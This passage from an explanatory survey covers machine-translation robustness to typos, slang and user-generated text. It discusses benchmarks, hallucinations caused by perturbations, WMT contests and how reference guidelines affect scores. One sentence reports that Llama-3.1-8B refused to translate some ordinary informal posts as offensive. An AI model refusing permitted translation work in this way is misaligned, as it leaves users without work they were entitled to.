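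These results also don't show that natural errors are easier to translate than swaps, because the natural errors changed fewer words and affected short words more often. Only 25% of the German words with more than four letters contained a natural error.

### Correcting the spelling first

An obvious remedy is to run a spell checker before translating. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google's spell checker and Google Translate, accepting the first suggestion for every mistake the checker detected.

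| Source language | Clean | Natural errors | After spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The spell checker recovered 18% of the lost BLEU in French and 32% in German, but made the Czech translations slightly worse. For Czech, it often offered a long list of possible word forms, so the first suggestion was a poor guess. Many of the French errors were real words used incorrectly, such as homophones and wrong verb forms, which are hard to detect without understanding the sentence.

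### Training on misspelled text

Belinkov and Bisk then tried to make the systems themselves less sensitive. One idea was to remove letter order from the input. Their meanChar model represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors:

v(word) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Every scrambled version of a word then has the same vector as the original, so scrambling can't affect the translation. But "Reise" (journey) and "Riese" (giant) also get identical vectors. On German, meanChar scored 27.53 with or without scrambling, about seven points below charCNN's score on clean text. On Czech, where word endings carry much of the grammar, meanChar scored only 3.73. Wrong keys do change the average, and they reduced the German score to 3.34.

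The other idea was to keep charCNN and train it on misspelled text. These are the German results, with one row per training set:

| Training text | Clean | Swap | Full shuffle | Wrong key | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Full shuffle | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Wrong key | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
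| Natural errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Shuffle, wrong key and natural mixed | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on one kind of noise helped with little besides that kind, although a model trained on words with fully shuffled letters could also handle swapped letters. Another model was trained on a mix of noise, with one kind chosen at random for each sentence. On every test, it scored within five points of the original model's score on clean text.

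The charCNN model learned to handle scrambled words, which is surprising because its detectors respond to letters in a certain order. Belinkov and Bisk inspected the detectors' weights and found that training on shuffled words made them nearly uniform across the six positions. A detector with uniform weights computes something close to an average, so the network had learned to do roughly what meanChar does. Training on mixed noise produced weights that were less uniform than these but more uniform than those produced by the other kinds of noise.

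The score of 34.59 on natural errors probably overstates what the model learned, because the training and test errors came from the same list. That list had about 2.5 wrong forms for each of 1,344 German words. Errors replaced 37% of the 4 million words in the training text, so each wrong form occurred about 440 times on average. The model could learn these forms like ordinary vocabulary, and the score doesn't show that it could handle errors missing from the list. The model also didn't see the correct spellings of the listed words during training, which probably explains its drop to 25.79 on clean text.

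Training on synthetic noise barely improved translation of text with natural errors. The best German model trained only on synthetic noise scored 15.59 on this text, compared with 14.02 for the model trained on clean text. In a sample of about 40 natural German errors, 34% reflected pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. None of the four rules for synthetic noise reproduces either kind of error, and later training methods try to close this gap.

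### Copied words, repeated phrases and unrelated sentences

A BLEU score of 3 means that a translation is useless, but users can receive very different kinds of useless output. Belinkov and Bisk illustrate this with the German version of a popular internet text, which claims that people can read words with scrambled letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The text itself is scrambled in this way. A native speaker who didn't know it translated it without trouble, but all three systems failed:

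- Nematus copied most of the misspelled German into its English output, including "kenie Rlloe" (for "keine Rolle").
- The char2char system repeated itself, writing that "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten" and then continuing with the same phrase.
- The charCNN system wrote mostly English words with no connection to the source, such as "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

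After mixed-noise training, charCNN's translation conveyed that the first and last letters are important, but it also included the phrase "it doesn't matter which technology in a word".

Copied German is easy to notice, but a fluent, unrelated sentence is more dangerous because a reader who doesn't know the source language may believe it. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, usually cited in later work as Lee et al.) gave the name "hallucinations" to translations "completely untethered from the source material". According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), this was the term's original meaning, before researchers extended it to summaries and other generated text.

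Their test adds a single token to a sentence. *Hallucination*, an online summary of the paper, describes the procedure:

1. Translate the original sentence and discard it if the translation is poor.
2. Insert one common, rare, medium-frequency or punctuation token at the start, at the end, just before the end or somewhere in the middle.
3. Translate the new sentence and compare the two outputs. If they have almost no words in common, count a hallucination.

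The comparison uses an adjusted BLEU that counts only single words and word pairs. By this definition, the team could make a German–English system hallucinate on 73% of the test sentences when it always chose the most probable next token, and on 48% with beam search. A small Transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. Adding perturbed sentences to the training data reduced the rate, mainly for the token types and positions used in training. Belinkov and Bisk found a similar pattern for spelling.

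Like an attack success rate, the 73% depends on the number of attempts. With over 300 tokens and four positions, there are more than 1,200 possible insertions per sentence. If a search tried them all and their effects were independent, a 0.11% chance per insertion would produce the 73%.

### Which sentences are vulnerable?

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) distinguish between hallucinations that occur when the input is perturbed and natural hallucinations, which occur when it is unaltered. They divide the natural ones into detached outputs, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, and oscillatory outputs, which repeat phrases. They don't count copied source text as a hallucination.

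They suspected that a model is most easily thrown off by sentences it has memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten German–English models on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs and calculated

memorisation of a pair = average score of models trained with it − average score of models trained without it

where the score is the chrF of the model's translation of that sentence. A high value means that the models translate the sentence well only if they have seen it in training. The team then inserted each of 30 common words at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 randomly chosen others. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only 1 of the others. Counting every insertion, there were 431 hallucinations in 3,000 attempts against 1 in 3,000.

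The difference is large, but it depends on how memorisation is measured. When the measure was exactly matching translations instead of chrF, the counts were 8 and 4. The memorised sentences were also odd, including one that consists of "mjam" four times, translated as "gobble" four times. Unusual sentences may be both hard to learn without memorising and easy to disrupt, in which case memorisation wouldn't be the cause of the difference.

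Raunak and colleagues have more direct evidence on natural hallucinations because they changed the training data themselves, adding 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs in different patterns. In one pattern, 21 German sentences each appeared with 1,000 different wrong translations, and the resulting model produced repeated phrases for 16 of the 21. In another, 21 English sentences each appeared as the translation of 1,000 unrelated German ones. The resulting model translated 8 of 21 new German sentences by reproducing an English sentence from its training data. BLEU on the ordinary test set barely changed, at 34.03 and 33.26 for the two models compared with 33.65 for a model trained without the bad pairs.

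### Hallucinations caused by typos

Misspellings can have the same effect as inserted words. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) deleted five letters from an English passage about the organisation Republicans Abroad. Their English–Chinese system had translated the original well, but its translation of the misspelled version was about website administrators who "have the right to retain or delete any content". From 50,000 sentence pairs, the team obtained 623 such cases by deleting letters, 270 by changing capitals and 1,307 by inserting a token at the start.

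Larger multilingual models fail this way less often. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested translation from English into 31 languages with the M2M-100 family of translation models, its smaller relative SMaLL100, and the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. They changed characters with a probability of 1%, capitalised some words or inserted a common token at the start. Average hallucination rates stayed below 0.3% for every model, whether the target language had little, moderate or abundant training data. For the languages with the most data, only SMaLL100 hallucinated. The test used at most about 400 sentences per language, so each rate represents only a handful of translations.

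The experiments count different things:

| Source | Change to the input | Original translation must reach | A hallucination is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | One inserted token | Adjusted BLEU above 0.09 | Adjusted BLEU of at most 0.01 against the original output | 73% or 48% of sentences |
| Raunak and colleagues | Common word at the start | Adjusted BLEU above 0.09 | Adjusted BLEU below 0.01 against the original output | 51 of 100 memorised and 1 of 100 other sentences |
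| Xu and colleagues | Deleted letters | BLEU above 0.3 | BLEU below 0.03 against the original output, and not a copy of the source | 623 cases from 50,000 pairs |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Light typos, capitals or an inserted token | BLEU above 9 and among the best 20% of sentences | BLEU below 3 against the reference | Under 0.3% on average |

The last row uses a 0–100 scale and a BLEU variant for multilingual text, while the others use a 0–1 scale. The fall from 73% to under 0.3% doesn't measure how much translation models improved, because the later test used fewer attempts per sentence, lighter noise and only sentences that all the models translated well.

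All four definitions are based on a collapse in quality or overlap, which isn't quite the same as output unrelated to the source. Guerreiro and colleagues found that their separate detectors for natural hallucinations would also have caught more than 85% of the cases. The rest were mostly serious mistranslations, copies of the source, or output in the wrong language.

ChatGPT failed in different ways from the translation models and never got stuck repeating characters. When asked to translate a sentence about sharks with the typos "humams" and "Mosb" into Lithuanian, it wrote a Lithuanian instruction to translate the sentence, followed by the English original with both typos corrected. It had evidently understood the misspelled words but didn't translate the sentence. Most of its hallucinations disappeared when it was asked to translate the same input again, so a single failure is weak evidence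 that a model can't handle a sentence. Training a language model to follow instructions also seems to reduce hallucinations. In *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023), Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of LLaMA, hallucinated less than LLaMA itself when the input was perturbed.

Whether a sentence causes a hallucination depends on the target language as well as the source text. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 2,178 English sentences that caused hallucinations when translated into Chinese. Only 5 to 19 of them did so for each of the other target languages. Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals were common triggers.

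The position of a change also matters. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes an experiment with 200 sentences that a system had translated well. Inserting a token unknown to the system did far more damage than inserting a common Romanian word, and the damage was greater when the token came earlier.

### What happens inside the network

Xu and colleagues used their cases to compare how a model works when it translates properly and when it hallucinates. For each target token, their method traces the prediction back through the network and divides a total contribution of 1 among the source tokens and the target tokens already produced. In normal translations, the contributions shifted from one source word to another as the model produced the output. In hallucinations, they stayed almost fixed on a few source tokens, mostly near the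 start of the sentence.

The source's total share was slightly higher in hallucinations, which contradicts the idea that a hallucinating model stops using the source. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports the opposite, but for hallucinations caused by perturbing the beginning of the translation instead of the source. The two kinds of perturbation may cause different failures.

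The patterns that Xu and colleagues found also occur in natural hallucinations. They trained a small classifier on the artificial cases and tested it on about 400 human-labelled translations per language pair. Given a natural hallucination and another translation, the classifier would rate the hallucination as more suspicious 91% of the time for German–English and 97% for English–Chinese. However, these patterns don't show which part of the network went wrong. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, link hallucinations mainly to a deficient encoder, especially its table of token vectors. They also found weaknesses in the attention between decoder and encoder, though this attention corrected some of the encoder's errors.

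In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) examined how the encoder processes an error that it handles well. They took speeches from the European Parliament and put one error in each sentence where possible: a wrong article, a wrong preposition, or a singular noun in place of a plural or the reverse. They tested four encoder-decoder models (OPUS-MT, M2M100, MBART and NLLB). In English–Spanish, one error lowered the unmodified models' scores by between 0.66 and 1.36 COMET points. They also fine-tuned one version of each model on sentences with errors and another on clean sentences, to separate the effect of the errors from that of additional training.

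They then made three measurements at each layer of the encoder:

- **Detection.** A simple classifier tried to tell from a word's vector whether the word was wrong. It generally improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In models trained on errors, it became worse again in the later layers.
- **Correction.** The team compared the vectors of the wrong words with those of the correct words, using a similarity measure named centered kernel alignment (CKA). The distance, 1 − CKA, generally shrank from layer to layer, and came close to zero in models trained on errors.
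- **Attention.** An attention head is one of several units in a layer that each decide how much a word's vector takes from the other words. The team switched off one head at a time and looked for those whose absence left the wrong word farthest from its correct form. They named these Robustness Heads.

For English article errors, the Robustness Heads attended mainly to adjectives and nouns, which makes sense because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Number errors were easier to detect in French than in English, with peak scores of 0.84 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. French articles and adjectives usually agree with the noun, so the surrounding words reveal the error.

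Issam and colleagues conclude that the encoder first detects an error and then corrects it. Their best causal evidence is an experiment in which they trained only part of each model on errors. Training only the encoder made the models almost as robust as training everything, while training only the decoder did not. This shows that changing the encoder is enough to make the models robust to these errors, but not that the encoder detects errors before correcting them.

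The layer measurements are weaker evidence for that mechanism. A classifier can find information in a vector that the translation model never uses. Two words in the same sentence also become more alike as the encoder mixes in their shared context, even if nothing corrects the error. And CKA subtracts the average from each set of vectors before comparing them, so it would miss a shift that was the same for every wrong word. The team did intervene by switching off attention heads, but they measured the effect on the vectors, not on the translations. Tsuji and colleagues switched off typo-sensitive units and measured the loss in accuracy. The findings also may not apply to spelling, because a wrong article is a familiar word with its own vector, whereas "doctro" reaches the encoder in fragments.

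Some of the errors also changed the meaning. Issam and colleagues based the wrong English prepositions on learners' mistakes, but drew the French ones at random from a list that includes "avec" (with) and "sans" (without). Wrong prepositions lowered the unmodified models' scores by 1.8 to 3.0 COMET points in French–Spanish, more than in any of the four directions from English. Part of this loss probably occurred because the models correctly translated the wrong preposition. After training on such errors, the loss was below 0.5 points, because the models had learned to produce the original meaning despite the changed word. If a user writes "sans" and means it, a model trained this way may translate it as "with".

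## How do translation models handle text that people really write, and what is a correct translation of it?

In May 2018, Google Translate turned the English sentence "#nlproc is actualy f\*ing hARD tbh" into French that means roughly "#nlproc is in the process of f\*ing hard hb". Michel and Neubig (2018) made up the sentence for *MTNT* to combine several habits common in online writing: a hashtag, a typo, a masked swear word, stray capitals and "tbh" for "to be honest". The letter swaps and wrong keys that Belinkov and Bisk tested cover only the typo.

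### A test set made of Reddit comments

Michel and Neubig wanted real examples, so they built MTNT (Machine Translation of Noisy Text) from comments on the discussion site Reddit. It covers English–French and English–Japanese in both directions. They collected it as follows:

1. Download comments and discard those that contain a web address, come from a bot or are clearly in another language.
2. For English and French, keep only comments with at least one word that never occurs in a large body of clean text, of the kind used to train translation systems.
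3. Train a simple language model on the clean text, and keep a comment if at least one of its lines is less probable than 99% of the clean sentences.
4. Remove the most extreme and the mildest cases, pick 15,000 comments per language at random and send them to professional translators.
5. For the test sets, split the comments into sentences by hand and throw out poor translations, which leaves about 1,000 sentences per direction.

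A commercial spell checker found 2.18 spelling errors per 100 English words in the test set, compared with 0.21 in a standard set of news articles. Grammar errors (0.56 per 100 words), emojis (0.29) and profanities (0.24) were rarer. Since the comments were filtered to select noisy ones, the average Reddit comment probably contains fewer spelling errors.

Michel and Neubig trained an English–French system mainly on parliamentary proceedings. It scored 33.5 BLEU on news and 21.8 on MTNT, but misspellings explain only part of the gap. The filters select text that is improbable given the usual training data, whether because of its spelling, slang or subject. A correctly spelled comment about a video game might pass every filter if it named an obscure character. One of the French test sentences, "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?", has no spelling errors. It means "I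 miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?", but the French–English system began its translation with "I do not know what is going on in the metro". The idiom for sulking and the colloquial word order probably caused the error.

Some of the gap comes from correct wording that BLEU counts as a mismatch. The system wrote "I do not" and "it is not" too often and "I don't" and "it's" too rarely.

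Additional training on the Reddit data raised the English–French score to 29.7, but the French–English model still mistranslated the sulking sentence, as "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?". Michel and Neubig conclude that unfamiliar style and subject are not the only difficulties in noisy text. Their examples are consistent with this, but they only show that one pass over a small training set was not enough.

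Peters and Martins point out that the effect of noise is hard to isolate in MTNT because the dataset has no corrected source sentences. Later datasets include them. *PheMT* (2020) isolates one feature at a time by comparing BLEU scores for the original sentences with scores for versions in which only that feature is standardized. Spelling out abbreviated nouns changed the scores of five models by between −0.2 and +0.7 points, so these abbreviations had little effect.

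### The WMT robustness contests

In 2019, WMT ran a contest on translating new Reddit comments, collected in the same way. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports 23 entries from 11 teams. The system described in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux, 2019) had the highest BLEU score in all four translation directions. In French–English it scored 47.9, against 25.6 for the organisers' baseline.

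Much of that 22-point gain probably came from better translation in general. The second-placed team, from Charles University, started with a large Transformer that scored more than 10 points above the baseline before any training on Reddit text. Training on MTNT added only about two more points. Bérard and colleagues gained over five points by removing bad sentence pairs from their training data, which also reduced hallucinations.

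Other methods targeted particular features of the text. Bérard and colleagues lowercased all words and added a tag to those that had capitals, so that the network no longer processed "EVERYWHERE" and "everywhere" as unrelated tokens. Their system did markedly better than the closest competing systems on words in full capitals.

Professional translators also rated the outputs, and their ratings agreed closely with BLEU (correlations of at least 0.94). The top-rated system differed from the one with the highest BLEU score only for English–Japanese, where the translators preferred the system from the Japanese company NTT, which scored about one BLEU point lower. Li and colleagues found that NTT's system used more colloquial Japanese.

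The 2020 contest made the task harder by not telling teams what kind of text they would have to translate. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three sources of text: comments by Wikipedia editors, Reddit comments and sentences from a collection of recorded speech. In a second round, teams received about 10,000 example translations from one of these domains. Only Naver Labs entered this round, and its BLEU score rose in all four translation directions it tried, including one where the examples came from a different kind of text than the test.

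Translators rated each output from 1 to 5 and flagged "catastrophic" errors, which change the meaning in a way that could mislead or harm someone. Reversing a negation or a sentiment counts, as does adding an insult.

| Test set | Systems' outputs with a catastrophic error | Human translations with one |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 49–76% | 23% |
| Reddit comments | 36–51% | 16–18% |
| Recorded speech | 6–15% | 4% |

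The rates for Wikipedia comments aren't representative of ordinary use, because the organisers oversampled abusive comments and then selected those that their own system seemed to mistranslate badly. The rates for human translations are also suspiciously high. Specia and colleagues suspect that some raters flagged abuse already in the source. Even so, the systems did far worse than the human translators on every set.

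Agreement between BLEU and human ratings was weaker than in 2019, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.97. In Japanese–English, a commercial system tied for the best BLEU score but had the lowest human rating. The Chinese company OPPO received the best human ratings on Reddit text in both directions, though it had taken no specific steps to improve robustness.

For *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) picked English Reddit comments for their non-standard language, wrote a standard version of each by hand for comparison, and had professionals translate them into five languages. GPT-4 was clearly the best system, but Bawden and Sagot caution that the comments may have been in its training data.

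### Which features cause which errors?

Misspellings and slang cause far more translation errors than odd capitals or punctuation. Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Koponen (2024), in *Effects of different types of noise in user-generated reviews*, studied 196 English Amazon reviews and marked 824 non-standard features in them. Professional translators, students, two translation systems per language and ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) translated the reviews into Croatian, Russian and Finnish, with no instructions about noise. An annotator for each language then recorded whether each feature had been kept, corrected or mistranslated. These are the shares that led to an error:

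| Feature of the review | Professionals | Students | Translation systems | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal words and symbols | 6.9% | 8.8% | 39.9% | 12.6% |
| Misspellings | 1.6% | 3.2% | 22.0% | 7.5% |
| Missing pronouns | 1.2% | 1.6% | 13.2% | 5.6% |
| Non-standard capitals | 1.3% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| Non-standard punctuation marks | 1.2% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| All features | 1.9% | 2.6% | 12.9% | 4.5% |

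Misspellings that produce another real word were especially harmful. A customer wrote "We just gave this game a way", meaning "away". One Croatian system translated this as "improved this game", and both Russian systems translated it as giving the game a road. ChatGPT translated it correctly in all three languages.

The averages combine translation systems with very different error rates. OPUS-MT, a freely available system used for Finnish, mistranslated 40 of the 84 misspellings, while one of the Russian systems mistranslated 3. Without OPUS-MT, the average for misspellings would be 17% instead of 22%.

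Some of the errors attributed to people are also debatable. "I bought 2 of this and tried to test first" can mean that the customer tested the first one or began by testing them. The professional translation used the second meaning, but the Croatian annotator read the sentence the first way and marked the translation as wrong.

Supryadi, Pan and Xiong (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, examined much noisier text, 1,001 Indonesian comments from Twitter. They labelled each comment with up to ten types of noise, translated it into Chinese with four NLLB models of different sizes and classified the errors. Their quality score subtracts penalties for errors from a maximum of 100:

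score = (1 − total penalty / number of source words) × 100

A minor error adds 1 penalty point, a major one 5 and a critical one 10, and hallucinations carry triple the penalty. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, scored 2.2 and the largest, with 3.3 billion, scored 12.2. The average comment has ten words, so even the largest model received nearly 9 penalty points per comment, almost as many as for one critical error.

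Mistranslated and missing content were by far the most common errors, and most of them occurred in comments with slang or faulty grammar. This is weak evidence that slang and faulty grammar cause more errors than other noise, because they were also among the most common types of noise (647 comments had grammar errors). Errors in a comment with both slang and a typo are also counted under both, whichever caused them.

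Comparing the mix of errors within each type of noise is more informative. Jargon was much rarer than faulty grammar, but comments with jargon had more terminology errors (27 against 19 for the largest model). Across all four models, comments with slang had one hallucination for every 4.3 mistranslations, and comments with misspellings had one for every 6.7. Slang may therefore be more likely than misspellings to make a model hallucinate.

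A larger model reduced some errors but not others. Hallucinations in comments with slang fell from 81 with the smallest model to 67 with the largest, while omissions rose from 317 to 330.

### Should a translation keep slang, misspellings and emphasis?

Supryadi and colleagues told their human translators to correct grammar errors, keep emojis and translate slang consistently throughout the dataset. A system that imitated a grammar error in Chinese could therefore lose points. By contrast, the translators of MTNT had to keep all noise-related properties of the source, according to *CUNI System for the WMT19 Robustness Task* (2019).

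One argument for standardising is that readers mostly want to know what a post says, and typos only make that harder. Bolding and colleagues took this view in 2023 when they used GPT-4 to clean MTNT's reference translations, assuming that a good system should turn noisy input into clean output. The argument against is that much non-standard writing is deliberate, like "LOVE LOVE LOVE it" in a review of a phone case, and a translation that drops the emphasis loses part of the message.

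Professional translators correct some non-standard features and keep others. In the experiment by Popović and colleagues, professionals corrected 91% of misspellings and 77% of informal expressions but kept 51% of the non-standard capitals. For "LOVE LOVE LOVE", the Finnish professional wrote the Finnish verb once, in spaced capitals ("R A K A S T A N"), which keeps the emphasis without copying its form. ChatGPT corrected 76% of all non-standard features, compared with 69% for the professionals.

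Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden compared the translation rules of four datasets in the 2026 version of *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*. Besides RoCS-MT, these were FooTweets (English tweets about the 2014 football World Cup, translated into German), MMTC (French tweets, translated into English) and PFSMB (French forum and social media posts, translated into English). "Transfer" in the table means using an equivalent in the target language, such as French "mdr" for "lol".

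| Feature | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Stretched words ("gooooal") | Standardise | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Unusual capitals | Standardise | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Repeated or missing punctuation | Standardise | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| Abbreviations ("gonna", "u") | Standardise | Standardise | Standardise | Transfer |
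| Acronyms ("TBH") | Write out if natural | Write out if natural | Transfer | Transfer |
| Emojis | Copy | Copy | Copy | Copy |

All four datasets correct spelling and grammar, as the professionals usually did with misspellings. They differ on features that writers may have chosen on purpose, and some of these differences come from what each dataset was built for. FooTweets was built for sentiment analysis, so its makers wanted to keep the feeling of each tweet. Bawden and Sagot had translators work from the standardised comments in RoCS-MT, partly because there is no single right way to reproduce a non-standard spelling in another language.

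The table simplifies the data. Where a dataset had no written rule, Nishimwe and colleagues inferred one from its translations. They left out MTNT because they found no published guidelines for it. It can also be hard to tell an error from a choice, since "u" is both a misspelling of "you" and a common way to write it.

### One sentence, two correct translations

A French post in PFSMB reads "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila je te rendrez heureus". "Stoplé" is "s'il te plaît" ("please") in standard French. The dataset's reference translation is "Thomas plizz leave nabila I'll make u happy". A translator following the RoCS-MT rules would write something like "Thomas, please leave Nabila, I'll make you happy." Both versions give the meaning correctly.

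Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, misread "stoplé" and produced "Thomas stopped, quit Nabila, I will make you happy."

A simplified BLEU that counts only single words and word pairs is enough to compare the three. If p₁ is the share of the output's words that occur in the reference and p₂ the share of its word pairs, then

score = 100 × √(p₁ × p₂)

The score here ignores punctuation and is case-sensitive, and no output is short enough for a length penalty. When the standard version is the reference, the informal version matches it in 5 of 8 words ("Thomas", "leave", "I'll", "make", "happy") and 1 of 7 pairs of adjacent words ("I'll make"). Its score is 100 × √(5/8 × 1/7) = 30. The mistranslation matches in 5 of 9 words and 2 of 8 pairs, so it scores 37.

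| Output | Standard reference | Informal reference |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, please leave Nabila, I'll make you happy. | 100 | 30 |
| Thomas plizz leave nabila I'll make u happy | 30 | 100 |
| Thomas stopped, quit Nabila, I will make you happy. | 37 | 0 |

So the choice of reference decides which correct translation wins, and with the standard reference the mistranslation even beats the informal but correct version.

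Style also affects the scores of neural metrics. When Nishimwe and colleagues gave Gemma the PFSMB guidelines, it made the same mistake but left out the final full stop, as the reference does, and the sentence's COMET score rose from 63.0 to 68.3.

### What happens when the prompt states the rules?

The team tested six language models on all four datasets, with no guidelines and with each dataset's guidelines in turn. Gemma-2-9B's COMET scores were:

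| Guidelines in the prompt | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 83.2 | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| RoCS-MT | 76.6 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 80.3 |
| FooTweets | 75.5 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 80.5 |
| MMTC | 75.7 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| PFSMB | 74.5 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 80.5 |

On RoCS-MT, Gemma did best with that dataset's own guidelines and worst with PFSMB's, which preserve the most features. On the other three datasets, it did better with any guidelines than with none, and usually slightly better with guidelines that preserve more features.

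Little of the almost nine-point gain on MMTC comes from the handling of slang. Many of its tweets begin with a list of usernames, and without guidelines Gemma dropped most of them. Its output had 11 usernames per 100 lines, compared with 88 in the source. All four sets of guidelines include an instruction to copy usernames. Even the RoCS-MT guidelines, which have the opposite policy on style, raised the score by 7.7 points, so the choice of style accounts for about one point of the gain.

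Other models responded differently. TowerInstruct already copied the usernames and scored about 88.9 on MMTC with every prompt, because it largely ignored the instructions. Llama-3.1-8B refused more posts as offensive, probably because the guidelines ask for uncensored profanity. It refused 6% of PFSMB posts with that dataset's guidelines and 3% without guidelines. Such refusals lower the average score but are not evidence of how well a model understands noisy text.

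COMETKiwi, which scores translations without references, again tended to give standard language higher scores. On FooTweets, the PFSMB guidelines gave Gemma its best COMET score but its worst COMETKiwi score (78.8, against 80.0 with the standardising RoCS-MT guidelines). Some of the lower scores are deserved, since attempts to preserve slang can introduce errors. For example, when the prompt said to keep abbreviations, Gemma translated "mtn", short for "maintenant" ("now"), as "rn now" ("right now now").

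Human judges tended to prefer translations made with the matching guidelines, at least on PFSMB, the more informal dataset. Three annotators judged 50 sentences from each of two datasets. On PFSMB, they rated the version with guidelines better overall for 19 sentences and worse for 6, with 25 ties. On RoCS-MT, they rated it better for 15 and worse for 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The annotators saw both the guidelines and the reference, so their ratings don't show which style readers would prefer without being told the guidelines.

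Nishimwe and colleagues recommend that, if style doesn't matter, researchers use a scorer that needs no references, or several references that range from standard to informal. If a particular style is required, they recommend putting its rules in the prompt and scoring the output against references in that style, ideally with a language-model judge that is given the same rules.

Scoring without references looks less suitable because COMETKiwi, which works this way, scores standard language higher. Using several references looks safer. In the example about Thomas, a score that accepts matches with either reference gives both correct translations 100 and leaves the mistranslation at 37. Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, have since added alternative references to their dataset. The judge with guidelines is still only a proposal, because Nishimwe and colleagues tested only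 BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi.

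## Are recent translation models less sensitive?

The systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested in 2017 were each trained from scratch on a single language pair, and one letter swap per word ruined their translations. Later systems were trained on far more text, often in many languages, and some are general language models. Peters and Martins asked whether these systems still need special protection against typos. They found them far less sensitive, although the open ones use no technique aimed at noisy input.

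### Four systems and four kinds of typo

The comparison covers four kinds of system. OPUS is a family of small encoder-decoder models, one per language pair. NLLB is a single encoder-decoder model with 3.3 billion parameters that translates among 202 languages. Tower (short for TowerInstruct) is a language model with 7 billion parameters, derived from Meta's Llama 2 and tuned for translation among 10 languages. GPT-3.5 is a language model from OpenAI, which has not disclosed its architecture or training data.

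All of them translated sentences from FLORES-200, a standard multilingual test set, between English and German, French, Korean or Portuguese. Peters and Martins put a typo into 10% to 100% of the words: two neighbouring letters swapped, a letter missing, a letter doubled, or a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. They used each language's own keyboard layout. A Korean syllable block takes several keystrokes, so they broke the blocks into keystrokes before adding typos. For English–French, the clean COMET scores and the COMET-slopes (the points a system would lose if every word had a typo) were:

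| System | Clean COMET | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

On clean text, the four systems are within about one point of each other. With swapped letters, OPUS's slope is 16 times as steep as GPT-3.5's. OPUS, a conventional system built much like those from before 2020, is still brittle. So the improvement came from a change in the kind of model people use, and someone who runs a small single-pair model today is unlikely to benefit from it.

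OPUS was the most sensitive system in all 32 combinations of typo type and translation direction, and GPT-3.5 was the least sensitive in 31. The exception was Korean–English with doubled letters, where NLLB's slope was −4.2 and GPT-3.5's was −5.6. GPT-3.5 was generally weaker on Korean input. Its slope for swapped letters was −20.9 when translating from Korean, but no steeper than −6.8 from any other language.

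Tower was less sensitive than NLLB to swapped or missing letters when the input was in English, but more sensitive when it was in any other language. Tower probably handles misspelled English better because it is built on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text.

At a realistic rate of typos, say 2% of words, a slope of −71 predicts a loss of 1.4 COMET points, and a slope of −4.5 predicts a loss of 0.1. OPUS's true loss is probably somewhat larger, because its curve seems to fall steeply at first and then flatten. The average loss is modest, but a few sentences may still be translated very badly while most are translated well.

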